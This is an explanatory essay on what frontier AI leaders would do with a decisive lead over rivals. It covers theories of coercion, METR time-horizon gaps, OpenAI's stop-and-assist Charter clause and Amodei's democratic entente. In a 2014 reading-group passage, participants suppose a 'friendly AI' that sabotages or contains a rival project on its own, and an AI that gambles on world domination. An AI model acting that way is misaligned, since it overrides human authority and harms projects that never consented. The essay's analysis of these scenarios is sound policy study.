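# What frontier AI leaders say they would do with a decisive lead over rival developers

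## Why a developer that is ahead must decide what to do about the others

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead among developers with public models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot are some months behind. Since 2018, several people who run or used to work at these companies have proposed what should happen if one developer or group of countries gets far ahead of the rest. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, contains one such plan. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have published others. The proposals differ mostly in how they would treat everyone else who is still building AI.

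The plans concern AI at two levels of ability. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The higher level is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI would do the research that produces better AI, and each improvement would speed up the next. They call this rapid rise an intelligence explosion.

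### One safe system does not end the danger

Suppose a developer builds a very capable AI that is safe, in the sense that it does what its makers intend. The other developers keep working. They now know that such a system is possible, they have similar hardware and much of the same published research, and after some months one of them reaches the same level. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a rival can match the leader's capability without having done the work that made the leader's system safe. If an unsafe system at that level can do irreversible damage, the leader's success has only postponed the danger by the length of its lead, which is the number of months the next-best developer needs to reach what the leader already has.

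The risk of a catastrophe grows with the number of developers that follow the leader. If ten follow, and each has an independent 5% chance of building something catastrophic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The 5% is invented, and real failures would not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods. Still, the leader's own care does not reduce the risk from the other ten.

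There are two objections to this argument. If the leader publishes safety methods that are easy to adopt, rivals have little reason to leave them out. And the leader's AI, which will have kept improving, might protect everybody from an unsafe latecomer. Participants discussed that possibility in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One asked whether people would accept a friendly AI that waged war on a secret, unsafe project. Another, Sebastian Hagen, replied that such an AI would sabotage the project or contain whatever it produced, and would not need to attack any humans. Hagen thought that an AI with a large enough head start in hardware could even wait until the unsafe system existed. He preferred the terms "interdiction" and "containment" to "war". Whatever the term, somebody would still be using the leader's advantage against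 a project that never agreed to it.

### When a lead is decisive

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could form a singleton, his term for a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. For AI developers, the useful definition is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

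It is hard to tell when anyone has a decisive lead, even in hindsight. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another member answered that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third said that a government facing equal odds of hegemony and destruction would probably hold back, whereas an AI indifferent to risk might take the gamble. Grace granted that the United States might have managed it but thought that any small group inside the country would have struggled, and a company with a lead in AI is in the position of such a group.

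### What counts as coercion

Anderson (2010) notes in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that the great majority of philosophical accounts since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) follow him in treating coercion as pressure that one agent puts on another's will through threats. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* lists some of Nozick's conditions: the coercer makes a proposal, the target has to choose, and coercion has occurred only if the target gives in. A threat is a proposal to make the target worse off if it refuses, while an offer is a proposal to make it better off if it agrees.

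Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, distinguished brute force from coercion in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army that uses brute force takes what it wants whether or not the victim cooperates. Coercion works through the victim's choice, so it needs a harm that the victim can avoid by complying. Bombing a rival's data center would be brute force in Schelling's sense, while threatening to bomb it unless work stops would be coercion, and would succeed best if the bombing never happened. For AI rivals, it makes sense to count both as coercion, since the rival stops against its will either way. Coercion here means getting a rival to stop or comply by making refusal worse for it, through law, threat or force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports including law, describing the state's enforcement of it as one of the clearest and most important uses of coercion,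 traditionally justified on the grounds that it lets people cooperate and live together in peace.

Withholding goods is the difficult case, because "worse off" implies a comparison with some baseline, and the choice of baseline can turn the same act from an offer into a threat. In 1969 Nozick started with the normal and expected course of events as the baseline. If a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he will sell today only if the customer beats somebody up, he is making a threat, because the customer expected to buy as usual. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer. By the same reasoning, a government that has allowed AI chip sales to a country for years and then makes further sales conditional on inspections is threatening that country. If it had never allowed the sales, the same condition would be an offer.

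Harry Frankfurt thought this baseline was unstable. As the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains his objection, a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is merely making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative baseline is what the target would have without the proposer's contribution. Without the exporter, the rival would have no chips from that source anyway, so refusing to sell them is not a threat. Others use a moral baseline. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick himself based it on prior rights alone, and David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* mentions that some defenders of a moral account would also consider overall utility. On the rights version, an embargo is coercive only if the buyer had some claim to the chips. Alan Wertheimer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, held that several baselines are useful and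 that the choice depends on what is at issue.

None of this settles whether denial (withholding chips, equipment or models from a rival without threatening it) is coercion. The case against is strongest when the leader makes no demand, because Nozick's account of coercion requires a proposal. Once the leader sets a condition for restoring supply, whether denial is coercion depends on the baseline against which the rival's situation is judged.

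These accounts are what *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls "coercee-focused", meaning that they look at how the target's situation changes. With AI plans, it also helps to look at the coercer and ask who takes each step, against whom and with what authority. The answers depend heavily on whether the rival is another company under the same law or a foreign state.

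| Step | What the leading side does | Against a company under the same law | Against a foreign state | Coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Gives the rival something for stopping or joining | The leading company can do this itself, within competition law | A company or a government can do it | No |
| Denial | Withholds chips, equipment or models | Any supplier can refuse to sell, within competition law | A government can impose export controls | Disputed |
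| Legal compulsion | Orders the rival to stop, with penalties for refusal | Only the state has the authority | Hardly available, unless the foreign state has accepted a treaty | Yes |
| Threat | Announces harm unless the rival complies | Mostly a crime for a private company | A government can do it, by economic or military means | Yes |
| Force | Seizes, sabotages or destroys what the rival needs | Only the state, through police and courts | A government's act, and possibly an act of war | Yes |

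A leading company has very little power of its own to coerce rivals. It needs its government to stop a domestic competitor, and that government has no legal authority over a foreign state's project. To influence a foreign project, the government can only make offers, deny it resources, make threats or use force.

### How large leads are at the end of 2026

Public estimates mostly compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

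Open-weight models trail the frontier by more in cybersecurity than in general capability. In an October 2026 finding listed under *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with an average lag of four months in general capability since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The two cybersecurity estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show a clear trend.

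These figures are only a proxy for one developer's lead over the next. The gap between the big American companies can be close to zero. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that in October one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53 on the same index, though another Anthropic model scored 58. Kimi scored 55, so the ranking also depends on which index one picks. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and outsiders have little means of checking. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

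### What a lead in months amounts to

METR also provides a way to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a human expert needs for each of many tasks, most of them in software, and then fits a curve for each AI that relates task length to the chance of success. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

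Suppose a leader and a follower both stay on this trend, with the follower L months behind. If the leader's horizon starts at h, then after t months it is h × 2^(t/3.6), and the follower's is h × 2^((t−L)/3.6). The leader's horizon is therefore 2^(L/3.6) times the follower's, whatever h and t are. The table applies this ratio to the current gaps and to the gaps of 12 to 24 months considered in some of the plans.

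| Lead | Ratio of time horizons | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 13.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.9 | 6.2 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.4 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 14 minutes |

The ratio is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that scales both sides' horizons equally cancels out of the ratio, but a change in the doubling time of up to 10% in either direction would put the 24-month figure between about 67 and 170.

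It is less clear what a ratio of ten means. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that the difficulty of tasks for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily after that, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The ratio's meaning also depends on the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR-based extrapolations imply, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October. If the true doubling time in such work were seven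 months, a year's lead would mean a time horizon about 3.3 times as long.

The assumption that both sides stay on one trend could fail in the other direction if an intelligence explosion is beginning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's central estimate from the Anthropic study as saying that capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If one developer alone kept up double speed for a year, a three-month lead would become 15 months of ordinary progress, a factor of about 18, whereas the factor would stay at 1.8 if everyone sped up together. Grace argued in 2014 that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world,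 which suggests that the rest of the world is moving about as fast.

Even a 100-fold difference in task length does not directly measure economic or military power. Grace's group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The leading developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller multiple, but there is no known rate at which task length converts into output. One participant objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could steal efficiently or gain control of the right small part of the world, such as the armies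 of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He expected that a dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft. He did think a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, provided that the change was fast and few people had seen it coming.

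## Giving way to a rival: the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop and assist

The oldest of these plans is OpenAI's, and it covers the case in which a rival has the lead. In its Charter, published in April 2018 when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI promised to stop racing and help a rival under certain conditions. The plan involves no coercion because the trailing developer withdraws voluntarily.

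### What OpenAI promised

The promise takes up three sentences under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

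Stopping could help by giving the leading developer more time for safety work. Suppose that developer is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of everyone else, and its safety team wants six more months before the final training run. While OpenAI is racing, the developer can take only three of those months without losing its lead. If OpenAI stops, it can take all six and still be three months ahead, and OpenAI's researchers and computers could shorten the work.

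If OpenAI stopped competing with a leading rival, the time that rival gained would depend on how far the next developer was behind OpenAI. At the end of 2026, Google is about level with OpenAI on some public measures, so Anthropic would gain hardly any time if OpenAI alone withdrew. The promise would give the leader much more time if every developer near the frontier had made it, but the Charter commits only OpenAI.

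Other parts of the Charter explain why a company might agree to this. OpenAI says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. A company with that aim has no reason in principle to care who builds it first. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to being on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. OpenAI is therefore supposed to compete until the trigger is met and then stop, after hiring people and raising money to win.

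### What the promise leaves open

The Charter does not say who decides whether a rival qualifies, so by default OpenAI would, although it has the most to lose if the answer is yes. The Charter gives the rival no right of appeal and does not require OpenAI to publish its reasoning or even to consider the question regularly. OpenAI would also have poor information, because a project close to AGI has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

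"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and data centers. The technology newsletter Tech Brew calls the promise a "merge and assist" clause and describes OpenAI as donating its resources to the rival, but the Charter mentions neither a merger nor a donation. "Stop competing" could likewise mean that OpenAI would stop training more capable models but keep selling ChatGPT, or that it would have to give up ChatGPT too, since the revenue pays for the research.

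Competition law is another obstacle. OpenAI could legally stop work on its own, but US law normally prohibits two competitors from agreeing that one will leave the market, and the government can block a merger that reduces competition. The "case-by-case agreements" would probably need at least the government's tolerance.

The promise's most serious omission is the case where a careless rival is ahead. OpenAI has made no commitment for that case, so it would presumably keep racing, with the rival's carelessness as an added reason. Its leaders came closer to addressing the problem in 2023, when they proposed an international body to inspect superintelligence projects. The Charter has only a general commitment to cooperate with research and policy institutions. The promise therefore covers the rivals that worry OpenAI least and leaves out unsafe rivals, whether ahead or behind, which are what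 make a lead dangerous.

### The fear of one person in control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit arm that could raise much more money than a charity. Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted control of it, and the other founders opposed this, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, explained their doubts in a September 2017 email to Musk and Sam Altman, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. They described OpenAI's goal as avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear of one under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but concluded that OpenAI should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator either.

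They also had doubts about Altman. In the same email, which California Insider quotes, they told him they did not understand "why the CEO title is so important to you". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Brockman wondered in his journal whether OpenAI wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI.

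Musk left the board in early 2018, and OpenAI published the Charter that April. The link between the emails and the promise is circumstantial. Founders who feared that any one person might win, including one of their own, had a motive to commit the company to something other than winning. But the promise is an imperfect answer to that fear, because helping the leading developer makes it stronger. The promise reduces the danger of a dictatorship only if "value-aligned" excludes anyone who would want one.

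Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, helped to draft the Charter, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. During negotiations over Microsoft's investment in 2019, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping the stop-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now contained a provision allowing Microsoft to block any merger by OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the magazine's account, in which Altman denied that the provision existed and Amodei read it aloud. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

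Amodei runs a competitor, and the story rests largely on his notes and recollections. If it is right, an investor could veto a merger, the most complete form of assistance, a year after OpenAI had promised to assist. OpenAI could still have stopped training and shared its research without merging. Amodei's reaction suggests that he saw the clause mainly as a promise to merge.

### Anthropic as the rival in late 2026

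Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help today. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an argument that Anthropic qualifies because of its safety-focused culture and Constitutional AI, its method of training models against a written set of principles, and that OpenAI should therefore give up the race.

Whether Anthropic is value-aligned depends on which values the Charter means. The phrase most naturally refers to the Charter's own aims that everybody should benefit from AGI and that nobody should use it to concentrate power unduly. Anthropic's chief executive helped write those aims, so OpenAI would struggle to claim that he does not understand or share them, but it could argue that his company has since moved away from them.

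Whether Anthropic is "safety-conscious" is easier to dispute. If the term means careful enough to build AGI safely, Anthropic might not qualify, since in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. If that test were strict enough, no developer would pass and OpenAI would never have to stop for anyone. A comparative test fits the clause's purpose better, because it asks whether Anthropic is careful enough that one well-supported project would be safer than two hurried ones. Anthropic plausibly meets that standard, even if OpenAI doesn't consider it the more careful of the two.

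The trigger requires a better-than-even chance of AGI by December 2028. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Charter sets a lower bar for AGI, which only has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the trigger allows an extra year. On these forecasts, some developer is more likely than not to build AGI by the December 2028 deadline.

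The Remote Labor Index measures economically valuable work more directly, by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The odds of an acceptable result had risen from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase in little more than a year. Another 27-fold increase in the odds would bring the score to 95%. Freelance projects on a computer are only part of the economy, so even 95% would not prove that AGI in the Charter's sense had arrived, but the trend supports a forecast that AGI is more likely than not within two years.

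Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much shorter than the two-year window. Growth by a factor of 27 in about twelve and a half months is roughly 30% a month. Anthropic's odds are about 2.6 times OpenAI's, which at that rate is a lead of three to four months. This may overstate Anthropic's lead, because the comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also released in November.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic has a 75% chance of reaching AGI by December 2028. If only its own success counts, it easily passes the Charter's 50% threshold. If it must also get there before OpenAI, the chance is lower. With a lead of about four months, and with each company's arrival date independently uncertain by about six months (one standard deviation), Anthropic would be first roughly two times in three. If its success and its place in the order are independent, the chance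 of both is 0.75 × 2/3, or 50%, which is exactly on the threshold. The 75% and the six months are invented, but any plausible figures would give a result close enough to the threshold to be disputed.

The answer therefore depends on the words "before we do." By the same measures, OpenAI is also close to AGI, so it can say that no rival got close first. Outsiders cannot check this claim against the companies' unreleased models. OpenAI wrote the clause with a clear front-runner in mind. In a near tie, the clause gives the company a respectable reason to keep competing, even though a close race leaves the least time for safety.

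### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the Charter's conditions. The closest it came to a test was after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reported at the time that the board had approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as part of an effort to get him to replace Altman, and that the idea made little progress. TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023) carried a similar agency report on November 21.

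Sutskever, who was on the board and had voted for the dismissal, later gave a fuller account under oath in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He recalled a proposal, that Saturday or Sunday, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had made first contact. He said the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. He did not know what those obstacles were. He was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors were much more supportive. At the trial he confirmed the talks and said he had been "not excited" about a merger, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

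Helen Toner, another director at the time, also testified. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, quotes her as calling the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* presents the episode as evidence of how close the companies came to merging. That seems exaggerated, because Sutskever described the discussions as extremely brief.

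None of these accounts connects the talks with the Charter, and the Charter's conditions were not met. Anthropic was not ahead, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model, and the board was looking for a new chief executive, not responding to a rival close to AGI. Still, the other directors were willing to consider putting the company under a competitor's leadership, which most boards would not do.

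In the days that followed, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. If a board tried to carry out the stop-and-assist clause against its staff's wishes, it could end up with computers and model weights to offer the rival, but without the people who know how to use them. The staff might even start a new competitor.

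### What OpenAI agreed with Delaware and California

The Charter gained some legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, each set terms for not objecting to the change.

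The Delaware and California terms differ on the Charter. In Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the company would have the same mission as the nonprofit and would use the Charter's principles "to execute the mission", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company (the PBC) to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This directly requires only publication, although the wording implies that the company will act on what it publishes.

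The California terms require OpenAI to give the state 21 days' notice before certain changes, including a change of control or a change to the company's mission in its "Delaware charter", but edits to the OpenAI Charter are not on the list. The "Delaware charter" is a separate document, the certificate of incorporation that legally founded the company. The memorandum identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address, so it is not entirely clear whether OpenAI agreed to the text as it stood in October 2025 or to whatever the page contains at a given time.

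Campaigners welcomed what they saw as OpenAI's recommitment to the stop-and-assist clause, which the company's first restructuring proposal had not mentioned. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners also think the clause would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not there. They asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the promise.

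The restructuring also limits who could act on the clause. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, but its powers concern OpenAI's own safety practices, and the published terms do not authorize it to send staff or computing power to a competitor. The Foundation's board could go further by replacing the company's directors, but it would mostly be replacing its own members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board: Zico Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano.

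### Whether the promise still binds OpenAI

A copy of OpenAI's Charter page from August 16, 2026 has the clause unchanged, though some reports that April gave the impression that OpenAI had withdrawn the promise. The reports followed Altman's (2026) *Our principles*, which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) reported correctly that the statement does not mention stepping aside for another project. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* was wrong to treat the statement as a new version of the Charter and to call the clause "removed entirely". Altman published the principles on a separate page and did not write that they replace the Charter.

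A different clause did end that week, which may have added to the confusion. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its investors, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026) noted on April 27 that this provision appeared to have ended that day. OpenAI's duties toward a rival did not depend on it.

There is nevertheless a good case that the promise no longer has force in practice. When OpenAI introduced its public policy agenda in June, it said that five core principles guide its work, the same five as in April. Altman's April statement comes closest to the old promise when he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious safety problems. Collaborating is much less than ceasing to compete, and in this passage Altman neither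 specifies a trigger nor mentions a rival that is ahead.

OpenAI's latest proposal also differs from the Charter's promise to stop and assist. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want every laboratory to accept shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues shared rules are needed so that cautious laboratories are not left behind, and that it mentions having paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Since OpenAI complains about what it lost by pausing, it does not sound ready to withdraw altogether. Like the Charter, the new proposal names nobody to check compliance.

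The Charter's wording would also make the promise hard to enforce. A court would have to decide what "value-aligned" means and whether a rival's chance of success exceeds one half. The Charter also leaves the specifics to be worked out later, and courts are generally reluctant to enforce an agreement to agree. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from the version of its mission in its tax filings, so the mission now gives less support for enforcing the promise than it once did.

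There is a case that the promise still binds OpenAI, which has never revoked it. Altman committed in April to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he announced no change to the Charter. OpenAI's agreement with California can end only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, which arguably include whether to race a careful rival to AGI. Not For Private Gain argues that the mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete.

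The promise probably still has a weak legal effect. An attorney general could use it as evidence of what OpenAI's mission requires, and could press the directors to show they had considered it before entering a final race. A court seems unlikely to order OpenAI to give its computers to Anthropic. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by saying who would judge a rival and what help it would give, as the campaigners requested in November 2025. None of its later statements on its principles does so.

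If a state enforced the clause, the plan would become coercive, because the law would compel OpenAI, the trailing developer, to stop competing with the leader and help it.

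## Denying rivals chips and drawing them into a coalition: Amodei's entente

Unlike OpenAI's Charter, which covers a rival that OpenAI trusts, Dario Amodei's plan covers rivals he does not trust, above all the Chinese government. It assumes that the side he trusts is ahead. He set it out in two paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay from October 2024 that is mostly about how AI could help in medicine and in poor countries, and he calls it his "current guess". He wants a coalition of democracies to get clearly ahead in AI, then use the lead to reward states that join and put pressure on states that do not.

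### How the entente would work

Amodei expects AI to help cure diseases almost everywhere, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favor democracy. AI makes propaganda and surveillance easier, which helps autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when AI becomes powerful enough to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The coalition would begin by securing its own supply of chips and of the machines that make them. Its companies would train larger models as fast as they could, while its governments blocked or delayed adversaries' access to the same chips and machines. During the resulting lead, which might be only temporary, the coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries (the carrot) if they supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As membership grew, the worst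 adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else, which is to "give up competing with democracies" in order to receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

In a simple model, a state outside the coalition joins if the benefits of joining (B) plus the harm of staying out (P) exceed the value of what it must give up to get in (V). Each new member brings a market, engineers and soldiers, which raises both B and P for the states still outside, so early members make later ones more likely. For Norway, V is close to zero and the benefits alone are enough. For the Chinese Communist Party, V may include its hold on power, and it is hard to think of an offer of medicines and economic growth that would outweigh that. The plan therefore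 relies most on P, its coercive part, in dealing with the governments that worry Amodei most.

"Entente" is French for an understanding, and historians use it for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei took the term from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organization with close ties to the military. He says in a footnote that the paper lays out roughly the same strategy as his, but no such paper seems to have appeared. RAND has since published a quite different strategy in Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They would have the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

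### The comparison with Atoms for Peace

Amodei describes the carrot as "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States helped other countries get research reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise to use them only for peaceful purposes. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, asks whether the program wasn't a disappointment, since the nuclear stand-off continued. Its history gives little reason for optimism about the entente. The Soviet Union never gave up competing and in 1955 began a similar program for its own allies. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

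AI would be easier to take back than a reactor, because a developer that runs its model in its own data centers can cut off a country the same day. That makes access safer to offer, but it also lets the coalition use the prospect of withdrawal to coerce members. Once a country's hospitals and tax offices depend on the coalition's AI, losing it could leave the country worse off than if it had never joined. Nozick judges whether a proposal is a threat by comparing it with the normal and expected course of events. Continued service would by then be expected, so making it conditional on some new demand would be a threat.

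### What Amodei added in 2026

Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition in June 2026, at the end of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By then he thought AI would soon be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He compared a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On METR's current trend, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles ten times in three years, so the leader's AI would handle tasks about 1,000 times as long as its rival's.

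The mechanism is the same as in 2024 but described in more detail. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would use AI to defend each other, including by producing enough drones and cyberdefenses and sharing intelligence. They would also coordinate their safety rules, their approval of new drugs and their response to unemployment. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

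The conditions for joining changed more. In the 2024 version, a country could join by supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. In the 2026 version, it must also reject AI-powered repression at home and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against its own population. Democracies that already share these values would join first, and less natural partners could follow if they were willing to meet the standards.

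Amodei wants to make membership in the coalition as attractive as possible "and the costs of remaining ...". He would like the whole world to join eventually. If some repressive governments hold out, he thinks the coalition will still be the best way for democracies to "contain and outcompete" them.

### Where the steps fall on the scale of coercion

| Step | Who acts | Toward whom | Coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|
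| Secure and share chips and equipment | Member governments and their suppliers | Each other | No |
| Scale quickly | AI companies | Nobody in particular | No |
| Offer AI's benefits | Governments and companies | States that might join | No, an offer |
| Block or delay access to chips | Member governments, through export law | Adversaries | Disputed, as denial |
| Gain military superiority | Member governments | Adversaries | Yes, if it backs a demand |
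| Make the costs of staying outside clear | The whole coalition | Every state that has not joined | Disputed while it only withholds benefits, yes if it threatens harm |
| Get rivals to give up the contest | Member governments | Adversaries | Yes, if fear of a superior foe decides it |

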